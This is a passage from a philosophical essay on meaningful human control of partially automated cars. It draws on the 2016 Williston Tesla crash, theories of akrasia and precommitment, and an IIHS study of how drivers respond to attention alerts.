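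The question is harder still when several parties are responsible for a car. A driver, a manufacturer and a regulator all have a role-based duty to prevent collisions, and braking for a child serves all three duties. Their roles also require different things of them. For example, the driver must watch the road, the manufacturer must build a reliable sensor and the regulator must test it. Baum and colleagues accept that different parties can have separate duties of this kind, but an observer who sees the car brake still can't tell from that whose reason it has tracked.

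A role's demands also aren't necessarily good ones. When the delivery company tells its drivers never to stop between depots, it makes this part of their job, and a van that followed the instruction would be tracking a role-based demand. To exclude that demand, someone has to judge that it isn't a real reason, or that the cyclist's need outweighs it.

### What each reading costs

A system that follows intentions will carry out people's mistakes. If the car responds only to the driver's intention to overtake, it will move into the path of the motorcycle. Designers can correct many such factual mistakes without a theory of good reasons, because the driver also intends to arrive safely, and the car can follow this more distal intention instead. Evaluative mistakes are harder to correct this way. Kozlovski imagines a man who wants his car to run over his neighbour's flower bed in revenge. His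 intention to steer onto the lawn fits his larger plan, so none of his own more distal intentions need conflict with it.

A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, and most people would probably approve. They may feel differently about Kozlovski's other case, in which a gambling addict tells her car to take her to a casino, where she will gamble away her child's college fund. Her decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse to drive her. If it should not refuse, someone has to explain why it may disregard one bad motive but must respect the other.

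The case is especially awkward for Veluwenkamp, whose argument begins with an addict. If the woman lacks control because she can't respond to her good reasons, a car that wouldn't take her to the casino would bring her conduct closer to those reasons. The system of woman and car would then seem to be under more human control because the car overrode the instruction of the only human in it.

One possible answer is that people have a strong claim to run their own lives, and that this claim is itself a normative reason. A car that took account of every good reason might then still drive her to the casino. But somebody has to decide how much weight her choice carries when the money is meant for her child and the choice may come from an addiction. Calling the reasons "normative" doesn't tell a designer how much weight to give it.

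Kozlovski also considers a proposal to set moral limits in advance on what a car may take into account. Its designers could bar the car from lawns except in an emergency and forbid it to judge anyone's choice of destination. It would then spare the flower bed and still go to the casino. These limits seem sensible, but they don't follow from the distinction between motivating and normative reasons, because the car ignores a bad motive in the flower bed case and a good reason in the casino case. People have to choose the limits and may disagree about them.

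Even if everyone agreed on which reasons were good, those reasons often wouldn't settle what to do. Kozlovski takes from Raz the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, since a small rise in a lawyer's pay need not decide the matter. Ruth Chang thinks that in such cases a person can create a reason by committing herself to one of the options. If so, a system should sometimes follow its user's decision precisely because good reasons don't settle the choice and it is hers to make.

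It is less clear what a system should do when the user's preference shouldn't settle the choice. Kozlovski imagines an AI that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, when there are strong reasons on both sides and they don't favour either patient overall. The AI could give a good reason for choosing A, such as his age, but the doctor still couldn't explain to B why that reason counted for more than those in B's favour.

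## Can a driver fail to control herself?

The driver who died in his Tesla in 2016 was supposed to watch the road while the car steered. When a truck crossed in front of him, he neither braked nor steered. People usually describe the crash as a failure to control a car. He may also have failed to control himself, if he knew that he ought to be watching and let his attention go elsewhere. The theory of meaningful human control has to account for this possibility, because it treats a driver both as one source of the reasons the car should follow and as a part of the system that has to respond to reasons.

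### The crash near Williston

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign blame for them. On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving east on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling his speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across his side of the road. His car hit the trailer at 74 miles an hour, nine above the limit, and went underneath, losing its roof. The truck driver was unhurt.

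The trip had lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. The car recorded the last few minutes in some detail.

| Time before the crash | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6.4 minutes | The car slows almost to a stop and the driver takes manual control. |
| About 6.2 minutes | He switches the automatic steering on again. |
| 1 minute 51 seconds | He raises the set speed to 74 miles an hour, his last input of any kind. |
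| 1 minute 35 seconds | From here on, the car detects no vehicle ahead. |
| Up to 10.4 seconds | The two drivers could have seen each other. |
| 0 | The car hits the trailer. Nobody has braked or steered. |

While Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six times followed it with a chime. If a driver ignored the chime, the car would sound a louder one, display a final message, and then slow to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. On this trip the warnings never reached the louder chime, so he evidently put a hand back on the wheel each time.

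The 25 seconds in 37 minutes measure only how long his hands were on the wheel. The NTSB points out that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, and presumably a driver can look at the road with his hands in his lap. The Tesla driver did nothing as the truck turned, which is better evidence of inattention. The investigators concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash and that the Tesla driver was not paying attention, but they could not determine why. They found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs. His phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged to show whether he had been using them.

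According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Tesla's design contributed by allowing the car driver to disengage from the driving for so long. There is no record that the car identified the truck as anything. Its makers had not designed it to detect traffic crossing its path, and other manufacturers' emergency braking systems had the same limitation at the time. The failure was therefore more predictable than the explanation that the truck looked like the sky would suggest.

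### Two reasons in one driver

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain the crash as a conflict between two of the driver's own reasons. He intended both to hand over the operation of the car and to arrive safely. The car responded only to the first intention, because it could not detect the truck or that the driver was in no position to step in. They call this a control gap.

Some details of their account don't fit the car's data. They write that he had not touched the controls "for a long time", but he had adjusted the speed less than two minutes earlier. They also write that he didn't react to repeated requests to stay alert, but he had been responding to the warnings throughout the trip. They suggest that the car could have slowed down and stopped when he failed to respond, but it already had a similar procedure, which he never triggered. His responses made the conflict harder to detect, since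 the car registered a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention.

It is also unclear whether he had conflicting intentions in the sense that matters for self-control. Bratman's demand for consistency depends on what a person believes. If the driver believed his car could deal with crossing traffic, letting it drive was his way of arriving safely. His two intentions then conflicted only because of a fact he didn't know, as Lucy's did when she intended to drive straight on through the fog.

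The NTSB offers some support for this reading. It concluded that his use of Autopilot showed a lack of understanding of the system's limits. But it also noted that the owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and that he either didn't know this or didn't heed it. If he knew and took the risk anyway, he may have been acting against his own better judgement. If he didn't know, he made a mistake about his car that someone with perfect self-control could also make. The car therefore failed to serve its driver's distal intention, but we can't conclude from the crash that he failed to control himself.

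### How the puzzle arises

Suppose instead that a driver knows her car can miss things and intends to watch the road. When her phone buzzes, she picks it up and reads the message. Most people would call this a lapse of self-control, but that is hard to express in the theory's terms.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that every element of a system under meaningful human control, "including the human agents themselves", should respond to reasons as well as possible. People need the training and skill to behave as certain reasons require, just as a car needs suitable sensors. A driver's own conduct can therefore make the system less responsive to reasons. But to judge whether she controls that conduct, we seem able to compare it only with her own reasons, and she read the message because she wanted to.

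The philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of control leads to the same difficulty. Roughly, A controls B if A can bring B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card made with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses this definition to explain control over military machines. It breaks control down into having intentions about the thing and being able to make it behave accordingly. If A and B are both the driver, she controls herself when she can get herself to do what she wants. By this definition, she controlled herself when she read the message, because she wanted to read it.

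The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person controls something to the extent that its behaviour responds to her reasons.
2. The driver is part of the system, so her own conduct is one of the things that should respond to reasons.
3. When she does something intentionally, her conduct follows her proximal intention.
4. Conduct that follows one of her intentions responds to her reasons.
5. Therefore, whenever she does something intentionally, she is in control of herself.

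The argument is a reconstruction, and it poses a problem whether or not anyone has held it. Step 1 simplifies Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's view of tracking, and step 2 is also theirs. Step 3 is close to Mele's account of how proximal intentions work, although philosophers who think that some intentional acts involve no intention would reject it. Step 4 goes beyond Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who count intentions as reasons but never claim that responding to a single intention is enough.

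The conclusion is clearly false, so at least one step is wrong. One could drop step 2 and treat the driver only as a source of reasons, but the theory would then not address whether drivers are trained, sober or awake. It would also lose its best reply to the objection that machines can't recognise reasons, namely that the people in the system can recognise them on the machine's behalf.

Step 4 is the weakest step. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found that the definition based on Michon's model made it too easy for a car to count as controlled, and step 4 has the same fault. Responding to a single intention is not enough for a person to count as controlled either. But to reject step 4, we have to say what else the driver's conduct should have responded to.

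### Akrasia, weakness of will and self-control

Philosophers distinguish several ways in which people fail to do what they think they should. One is akrasia, a Greek word for lack of command over oneself, which means acting against one's better judgement. On Mele's account, an akratic person acts freely and intentionally while believing that something else would be better. The driver is akratic if she thinks "I should leave this until we stop" and reads the message anyway. Koi (2021) explains in *An Access Theory of Self-Control* that the traditional puzzle was how akrasia could happen at all if people choose what they judge best.

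Richard Holton uses "weakness of will" for a different failure. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention that someone forms partly to resist temptations she expects. She is weak-willed if she gives it up too readily. On his account, she can be weak-willed without acting against her judgement, because temptation often changes her judgement first. Suppose the driver resolved this morning not to touch her phone. When it buzzes, she reflects that the road is empty and the car has steered perfectly for half an hour, and decides that a quick look is fine. She does what she thinks best, so she isn't akratic, but if her resolution was meant for moments like this one, she has been weak-willed.

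A driver can also be akratic without abandoning a resolution. She may read a message against her better judgement even though she never made a resolution about her phone.

Self-control prevents both failures. It means keeping one's conduct in line with one's standing aims or best judgement despite a contrary motive. A driver can exercise it at the moment of temptation, by leaving the phone alone while it buzzes, or in advance, by putting the phone in the boot before she sets off. The second is often easier because she has no message to resist yet.

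A closely related puzzle is how the driver could control herself at the moment of temptation. If she wants to read the message more than she wants to ignore it, it is hard to see what would motivate her to stop herself. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argued in 1996 that this kind of self-control isn't an action. On their view, a thought may simply occur to her, perhaps of a stationary van round the next bend, and change what she wants. Mele thinks she can do more than wait for the thought. Even while she would rather read the message, she may be motivated enough to do something else that helps, such as deliberately picturing the van.

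Koi defines self-control as anything a person does to bring her behaviour into line with her intention despite competing motivation, whatever mental process she uses. This includes suppressing an impulse, going over her reasons again, choosing or rearranging her surroundings, and getting help from other people. The definition deliberately doesn't require the intention to be better than the temptation.

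It also leaves the driver's puzzle unsolved unless we specify which intention it refers to. Her behaviour perfectly matches her intention to read the message. Competition is possible only if the relevant intention is a different one, and the obvious candidate is her intention to watch the road until she gets home.

### Do distal intentions supply the standard?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want a car to respond to its driver's distal intentions as well as her proximal ones. This idea extends naturally to the driver's own conduct, though the extension is a reconstruction. On this reply, she fails to control herself when she acts on a proximal intention that conflicts with a distal intention she still holds. For example, she might act on an intention to pick up her phone while still planning to supervise the car all the way home.

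The reply has the advantage of adding nothing to the theory. It also explains why the driver's failure is a failure to control herself, since both intentions are hers and the standard is therefore her own. Because the distal intention can remain active while she acts, as it does in Mylopoulos and Pacherie's model, she can be in conflict with herself at a single moment.

One difficulty is that a distal intention may be worse than the impulse that overrides it. After a bad week on the roads, the driver might adopt a policy of never letting anyone merge in front of her. Suppose a nervous learner signals and she lets him in on a kind impulse, though she hasn't given up the policy. On Koi's definition she has lost control of herself, because the definition applies whether or not the policy was any good. That sounds odd, but under the theory of meaningful human control, a weapon can likewise be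 under control and serve a wicked purpose. There is no obvious reason why control over oneself should be different.

A more serious difficulty is that some akratic people aren't acting against any distal intention. When her phone buzzes, a driver might judge that it would be better not to read the message, and read it anyway, without ever having planned anything about phones. She may have a general plan to get home safely, but believe, even correctly, that reading two words won't endanger it, and still think she shouldn't do it with her son watching. She then acts against her judgement without acting against any plan. The standard therefore has to include her best judgement as well as her distal intentions.

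The driver may also change her plans. If she drops her intention to watch the road the moment it becomes inconvenient, the conflict disappears, and she would count as in control under the reply because she gave in so completely. To avoid this, the reply needs Holton's idea that a person can revise a resolution too readily. But "too readily" is an evaluation, so someone has to judge whether an empty road was a good enough reason to reconsider. The distance between the intention and the act doesn't determine whether it was.

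If an evaluation is needed anyway, one could leave out intentions and say that the driver fails to control herself whenever she doesn't respond to good reasons. This would suit Veluwenkamp, given his argument from addiction. It would also remove step 4 of the puzzle, because he denies that intentions are reasons.

But if we judge self-control by whether a driver acts on good reasons, we will find failures of self-control where there are none. A man might think that supervising the car is a waste of time, never intend to do it, and watch films all the way home with a clear conscience. He ignores excellent reasons to look at the road. He is reckless, and his car isn't safe with him in it, but his failing is a mistaken view of what he ought to do, not a lack of self-control.

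It seems best to use different standards for the driver and for the system. A driver can meet either standard while failing the other. Her self-control depends on her actual aims and judgements, together with some view of when it is reasonable to abandon an aim. Meaningful human control over the system depends on the relevant reasons of all the relevant people, including those in the next lane, who have reasons for her to watch the road whatever she has resolved to do.

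### Five versions of one drive

These standards are easier to tell apart if the outcome stays the same and only the driver varies. Suppose she is on the motorway in a Level 2 car, taking her son home from football. This morning she resolved to keep watching the road whenever the car steers, and she knows that it can miss stationary vehicles. A van has broken down in her lane. The car doesn't detect it, and she doesn't notice it during the few seconds when she could have braked.

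A driver might fail to control herself in at least five ways. The verdicts below come from applying the theories to an invented case, and philosophers who hold those theories might dispute some of the verdicts.

| What happens | Does her self-control fail? | Does she have guidance control? | Does the system track the danger? | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her son starts to choke, and she turns round to help him. | No | Yes | No | No |
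| She reads a message that she thinks she ought to leave. | Yes, at that moment | Yes | No | Yes |
| She talks herself out of her resolution and then reads it. | Yes, over time | Yes | No | Yes |
| The phone rings, and she answers from habit, forgetting her resolution. | Not strictly | Doubtful | No | Perhaps, for leaving it on |
| She tries to watch, but after half an hour her attention fades. | No | No, by that point | No | Not for the lapse itself |

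When her son chokes, she changes her mind for a good reason. She still thinks drivers should watch the road, but a child who can't breathe is more urgent, and we may suppose there was nowhere to pull over in time. She responds to reasons about as well as anyone could. The system still fails, because it depended on her watching the road when helping her son was more important.

The driver who reads the message against her judgement lacks self-control, but she can still have the control that responsibility requires. If she would have dropped the phone on seeing a police car, she probably passes Fischer and Ravizza's test for guidance control. She might not pass on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's stricter wording if she would put the phone down only for the police. But most people who read messages at the wheel would surely also stop reading if someone shouted from the back seat, so they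 can't escape blame by saying they were weak-willed.

How much blame she deserves may also depend on which ways of controlling herself were available to her. Koi argues that people differ in self-control largely because they differ in their access to ways of exercising it. Suppressing an impulse relies heavily on executive functioning, and some people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may not be able to do it reliably. Such a driver could still switch her phone off before leaving, if she thinks of it and doesn't need to be reachable. If she knows that willpower won't work for her and takes no other precaution, we would mostly blame her for that earlier omission.

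The driver who talks herself out of her resolution is harder to judge because, by the time she acts, she sees nothing wrong with what she is doing. A person who looked only at the moment of the crash would conclude that she was in full control of herself and had made a poor decision. We can see her failure only when we compare that decision with the resolution she made in the morning and notice that she had since learned only that the drive was boring. If the car had alerted her that the road ahead was closed to all other traffic, she would have had a real reason to reconsider.

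Forgetting is different because the driver never gives in to anything. On the definition used here, self-control requires a contrary motive, and she reached for the phone out of habit before any struggle could begin. It is unclear whether she had guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza count habit as a mechanism, and hers would probably have responded to a reminder, but nothing reminded her. If she is to blame, tracing gives the most plausible explanation. Like the pilot who should check his equipment before take-off, she should have made sure she could do her job, for instance by silencing the phone. Tracing doesn't settle every case, since she may have had no warning that she would forget.

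The driver whose attention fades is trying to do what she resolved to do. She isn't giving in to temptation, and more resolve might not help. When she needs to respond to the van, she can't. This makes her more like someone affected by a drug she didn't choose to take than like the driver who reads her messages. We could still ask why she set off on a long drive in a car that needed constant supervision, but that is again a question about what she knew about the car and herself.

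Tracking fails in all five drives, because neither the car nor anyone in it responds to the van. This is the correct verdict on the system, and an engineer can conclude from it that something has to change, but not what. A stronger will would help only the two drivers who give in to the message. Silencing the phone would also help the one who forgets. A car that detects stationary vans would help in every case, including the one in which the driver did nothing wrong.

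If Koi is right, some of these remedies are themselves forms of self-control. Koi holds that a person's surroundings can be part of her self-control, much as Clark and Chalmers held that a notebook can be part of someone's memory. A car that holds back a driver's messages because she asked it to in the morning would be part of how she controls herself. The car would no longer be a separate thing that she controls, and it would be a mistake to ask how much of the success was hers. Sven Nyholm has similarly suggested that if control over some kinds of AI is a form of self-control, it may be valuable in the way that self-control is.

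### Unwilling or unable

The moral difference between reading a message and losing concentration depends on whether people can stay alert while a machine drives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers need to find out when drivers are "in practice able and motivated to do their part". A driver may have the ability without the motivation, or the reverse, and the two cases may look the same from outside the car.

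The NTSB says that people are poor at monitoring automation and don't perform well on tasks that require passive vigilance, which means watching for something that rarely happens. It bases this on psychological research published between 1993 and 2010.

The oldest of the studies it cites is by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered, managed the fuel and monitored an automated system that was supposed to catch faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and rose or fell every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were much worse at noticing when it missed a fault. People seem more likely to stop checking a machine when it behaves consistently.

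This could be a problem for anyone supervising a car that has steered well for half an hour. But the same researchers found that people detected the failures very well when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. Participants in the busier sessions therefore seem to have missed failures because they were focusing on the tasks they had to do by hand, not simply because they were incapable of noticing them. Their performance depended partly on ability, since everyone's attention is limited, and partly on how they used their attention.

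Neither result applies directly to motorway driving. A driver in a Level 2 car has little to do except monitor, which resembles the condition in which people did well. But faults in the simulation were far more frequent than emergencies on the road, and it is easier to keep watching for something that happens often. The participants also flew a simulated aircraft for half an hour, without the distraction of a son or a phone, or the routine of a daily commute.

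The reasoning behind guidance control suggests testing whether drivers who miss failures are unwilling or unable to keep watching by changing their reasons and seeing whether their performance changes. Counting the missed failures can't show this by itself. If drivers stay alert for a large reward but otherwise drift off, they were able to watch and lacked a sufficient motive. If they miss the van even with a great deal at stake, asking them to try harder is pointless. Most drivers probably fall in between, able to keep watching for a while but with increasing effort.

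The Florida driver is hard to classify even with the car's data. He had used Autopilot for most of 41 minutes, long enough for his attention to fade. But he had taken manual control about six minutes before the crash, so the last stretch of automated driving was fairly short. He had also kept his hands off the wheel for most of the trip, which looks more like a settled way of using the car than a gradual loss of concentration. The NTSB found that he relied too heavily on the automation, which suggests that he may have seen no need to watch the road, a possibility none of the five drives covers. If so, he was neither unwilling nor unable to do what he thought he should.

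Being unable to control herself doesn't always excuse a driver. The British training card compares an operator to the handler of a police dog. If a well-trained dog behaves out of character because of something unexpected, the handler may have done nothing wrong, but if the trigger was predictable or the training poor, he may be entirely responsible. A driver whose attention fades is in the position of both handler and dog, since the behaviour she has to manage is her own. If she has drifted off on every long drive this month, she can't treat the next lapse as unexpected.

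The card also says that control doesn't have to be absolute to be meaningful. A driver's sudden illness doesn't show that she never had control, as long as such failures are not "routine or expected". A heart attack in a healthy driver is neither, but lapses of attention during long supervision may be both, if the research on vigilance applies to ordinary driving. A manufacturer who knows this can't rely on the driver's attention as it relies on the brakes. Ezio Di Nucci points out in *The Control Paradox* that people often introduce new technology to gain more control over a task. A driver may sensibly switch on Autopilot to make a long journey safer, but doing so may leave her supervising the car, which is the task she is least likely to do well.

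## May a car overrule its driver's momentary intention?

If drivers can't always rely on their attention or their resolve, a car could hold them to what they decided earlier. But such a car could also overrule them for reasons other than the driver's own, as in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's story about John.

John is going home late from work with the autopilot on. His car reaches the wreck that Lucy's car avoided and drives slowly around it. He knows he has a duty to stop and offer help, but he doesn't feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. A dashboard warning appears, saying that an emergency procedure is about to start. Within seconds the steering wheel and pedals no longer control the car, and it stops by the road with its hazard lights on. A voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help, while the car places an emergency call.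 He has no choice, and is starting to see how serious the accident is, so he gets out.

John's car applies the two-rule procedure, under which a legal duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that they are not necessarily advocating cars that enforce this duty.

### Her commitment, her good and other people's claims

Suppose a car blocks a message to its driver while the car is steering. It might do so because she asked it to that morning, because its maker thinks she will be safer, or because other road users have a claim not to be put at risk. The strength of her objection depends on which reason applies. If she requested the block, she can normally withdraw the request. If the block is for her own good, she can say that her safety is her own business, though this is less convincing with her son in the back. The claims of other road users are the strongest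 ground for overruling her, because she can't waive them.

When a car blocks a driver's momentary intention, the block is a form of self-control only if it rests on her own commitment, because only then does it hold her to her own standard. If a man thinks that supervising his car is a waste of time, a car that forced him to watch the road would make everyone safer, and forcing him might be justified, but he would not be controlling himself.

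John's case is less clear because he knows his duty. If he also thinks that he ought to stop, all things considered, then the car brings his conduct into line with his better judgement. But it would still have stopped if he had thought the duty absurd. By the tracking test, the car responds to the law and to the victims' interests, and its stopping only happens to match John's judgement. Lucy's car did respond to her plan when it swerved, but it corrected a mistake rather than preventing a lapse of self-control.

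### Ulysses and the mast

The classic case of binding oneself in advance is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to block their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be released. Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, describe this as authorising other people in advance to impose control on you. They think people do it all the time in milder forms, for example by accepting deadlines or giving a spouse a "license to nag".

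Heath and Anderson, like Koi, argue that self-control extends beyond the head. A self-controlled person may just have arranged her life so that she seldom needs willpower, though people usually picture her as having a great deal of it. Someone who wants to run in the mornings can put her running shoes in front of the coffee maker. Someone who wastes time online can remove the shortcuts to her favourite sites, since a short delay is often enough to stop her. A driver who puts her phone in the boot uses the same method.

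Advance arrangements work because people rank rewards differently when the rewards are still far off in time. Heath and Anderson represent this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. In a common version, a reward worth *A* on arrival is now worth *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience.

Suppose reading a message is worth 4 to the driver, and getting home having watched the road throughout is worth 10. She will get home 40 minutes after the message arrives, and her discount parameter *k* is 0.1 per minute. An hour before the message arrives, reading it is worth 4/7, or about 0.6, and the attentive drive is worth 10/11, or about 0.9, so she prefers the drive. When the message arrives, reading it is worth 4 and the drive only 10/5, or 2. Her preference has reversed, although she has learned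 nothing new about either option. If she discounted at a constant rate, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, and so would her ranking.

In this model, the driver does what she most prefers at each moment, including when she picks up the phone. Heath and Anderson therefore use regret to distinguish a failure of self-control from a change of mind. If she regrets having read the message, that suggests that in some sense she preferred all along to drive attentively.

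Some philosophers deny that relying on outside help counts as self-control. Burdman (2022), in *Diachronic and Externally-Scaffolded Self-Control in Addiction*, imagines Simón and Paula, who both have strong reasons not to drink at a nightclub. Simón feels the urge and suppresses it. Paula leaves every means of payment at home and asks a friend to watch her. On this restrictive view, only Simón exercises self-control, while Paula has found a clever way to avoid needing it. Defenders of the view compare Paula to a soldier who gets around her fear without conquering it, staying at her post because special glasses hide everything frightening from her.

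Burdman defends the inclusive view, on which both of them exercise self-control. He argues that people who stay off a drug after an addiction are a clear example of self-control, and that they mostly succeed by planning ahead and getting outside help. Koi also takes the inclusive view, but extends it beyond cases like Ulysses's ropes. An opponent can say that Ulysses lost control of himself and the ropes only prevented the fatal act. This is harder to say about an example from Neil Levy, in which someone uses a time lock to keep his drinks cabinet shut until six. He could still break in or walk to the shop, so the lock makes drinking harder but leaves it up to him. *Accessing Self-Control* (Koi, 2023) compares differences in self-control to differences in mobility, which depend on people's surroundings as well as their bodies. On that view, a car that holds back messages could help an impulsive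 driver exercise self-control, much as a ramp helps someone in a wheelchair get around.

The dispute matters less for cars than it may seem. Even if the restrictive view is right about Paula, her friend has her authorization to stop her at the bar, which a stranger would lack. A driver can authorize a car in the same way, whatever we call the result.

### When the earlier decision should give way

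An earlier decision isn't automatically better than a later one. Heath and Anderson cite a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski of women who had decided before labour to do without pain relief. Most changed their minds once active labour began, and almost all of these women returned to their original view within three months of the birth. If the lasting preference should always prevail, we would have to say that labour had made them weak-willed. Heath and Anderson find it easier to sympathise with the decision made in labour, and suspect some self-deception in the lasting preference, since the women fully appreciated the merits of pain relief only when they were in pain.

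The driver's case is different because she learns nothing from the buzzing phone that she didn't know in the morning. If she has given in to the temptation to check it many times, and asked the car to hold her messages for that reason, she already took the temptation into account when she made that decision. Her earlier decision has authority for this reason, and would have less if she had made it before she had ever driven with a phone.

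Circumstances can also change in ways nobody planned for. With wax in their ears, Ulysses's crew couldn't have heard him warn them about a rock. A driver might ask her car to hold all calls on the day her son's school needs to reach her. Designers can reduce this problem by letting some callers through, or by releasing messages after a minute's delay. Neither solution works for steering or brakes, where a minute is too long and no list of exceptions would be complete. A driver therefore needs a much better reason to let her car disable the pedals than to let it silence her phone.

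The most serious objection for real cars seems to be that a commitment imposed by a manufacturer isn't the driver's own. Drivers don't promise to obey a car by buying it, and they can hardly form a resolution by accepting terms and conditions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio criticise manufacturers who know the limits of their systems but use such terms to shift responsibility to drivers.

Heath and Anderson would reply that many of the most effective supports are "not built by us but built for us". British pubs used to call last orders fairly early, television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight, and the buses stopped running. All this helped people get to bed without having to decide anything. When such arrangements disappear, people have to rely more on their own discipline, and those with the fewest resources suffer most. Heath and Anderson acknowledge that this argument could be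 used to justify paternalism.

The reply shows that a support can help people control themselves even if they didn't choose it. But early closing helped with self-control only for drinkers who wanted to be in bed by midnight; it just made the others go home. Likewise, a manufacturer's default setting can become a driver's own if she understands it and keeps it for a reason of her own, but not if she leaves it on only because she has never found the right menu.

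These arguments suggest five conditions under which an override carries out the driver's will:

- She still holds the aim it serves, or has dropped it only because of the temptation.
- She chose or knowingly accepted this way of enforcing the aim, when she could think clearly and knew roughly what the temptation would be like.
- The intention it blocks is of the kind she meant to guard against.
- If something relevant changes, she can get out of it quickly enough.
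- The car would not act this way if she had not made the commitment.

Ulysses meets all of these conditions except the one about getting out. John may meet the first, but he never accepted the procedure, and his car would have stopped whatever he had decided. A speed limiter that the law requires in every car fails the last condition even if the driver is glad to have it and it helps her do what she intends, because she isn't the reason it is there. An override that fails the conditions may still be justified, but only by the driver's own good or by other people's claims.

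### Interlocks, speed assistance and driver monitoring

An alcohol interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample. A driver who knows that she sometimes drinks too much, and has one fitted while sober, is much like Ulysses. The case for overruling her is stronger than it is for the driver who wants her messages held, because alcohol impairs the judgement she would need to reconsider well. Heath and Anderson draw a similar contrast between someone who is drunk and someone who procrastinates while still in control of her actions.

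Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the local limit and warns the driver or resists pressure on the accelerator when she exceeds it. Driver monitoring checks for signs of inattention, such as hands off the wheel or eyes off the road. The table applies the five conditions to some typical versions of these systems.

| Device | What happens if the driver persists | Does it carry out her will? |
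|---|---|---|
| Interlock she has fitted herself | The car won't start. | Yes, if she understood it and has some other way to get help in an emergency |
| Interlock ordered by a court | The car won't start. | No, although she may agree with it |
| Speed assistance under EU rules | She can push through or switch it off. | It doesn't overrule her, but it can help her keep to a limit she means to observe. |
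| Monitoring that ends in a lockout | The car slows down and withdraws automatic steering. | Usually not, since the manufacturer sets the terms |

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made speed assistance, drowsiness warnings and a standard connection for an alcohol interlock compulsory for new types of car from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. It didn't require the interlock itself. For distraction warnings, the corresponding dates were July 2024 and July 2026. The regulation doesn't allow speed assistance to prevent a driver from exceeding the limit. The driver can turn the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. This helps a driver who wants to keep to the limit and switched the system off on impulse, but it works against the standing aim of a driver who never wants it. The reset therefore has to be justified mostly by other people's safety.

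The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rules on speed assistance and distraction, though courts there order interlocks for people convicted of drink-driving. In 2021, Congress told the road safety regulator to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving, with a final rule due in November 2024. The regulator asked for public comments early that year but missed the deadline. A car built to such a rule would stop drunk drivers who had never asked it to, so the rule would be justified mainly by other people's claims to safety.

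### Do attention reminders work?

The best evidence on how drivers respond to reminders comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car inferred attention from small forces on the steering wheel. Like the Tesla in the Florida crash, it escalated from a message on the display to sounds and finally a slowdown. It then turned off automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

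The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. Of these, 72 went past the first stage, and 16 of those escalated to a lockout. As the month went on, the drivers triggered more alerts but let fewer escalate.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | Up 26% |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | Down 64% |
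| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds | Down 0.37 seconds |

The drivers had learned to answer the alerts rather than to watch the road. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), IIHS president David Harkey says that people will nudge the wheel if they are trained to think that this is what paying attention means.

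The car responded to force on the wheel, which is only loosely connected to attention, much as the program that sorted wolves from huskies relied on the snow. In about half of the first-stage alerts for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers ended 126 alerts by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers looked at the road about 77 per cent of the time just before a first-stage alert, but only 56 per cent during it, because many looked at the display instead.

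The inattentive drivers could notice an alert and respond within about three seconds, and they got better at avoiding the penalty. This suggests that at least some of them were choosing when to attend, rather than being unable to do better. A reminder can help a driver who means to watch the road, but one who would rather read messages can rely on it to signal when to look up and keep reading until then.

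The number of lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter serious misuse. They may, but 12 of the 16 involved the same driver, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds. The study was also small, and the video didn't show where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts. The researchers examined behaviour only around alerts, so they can't say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip.

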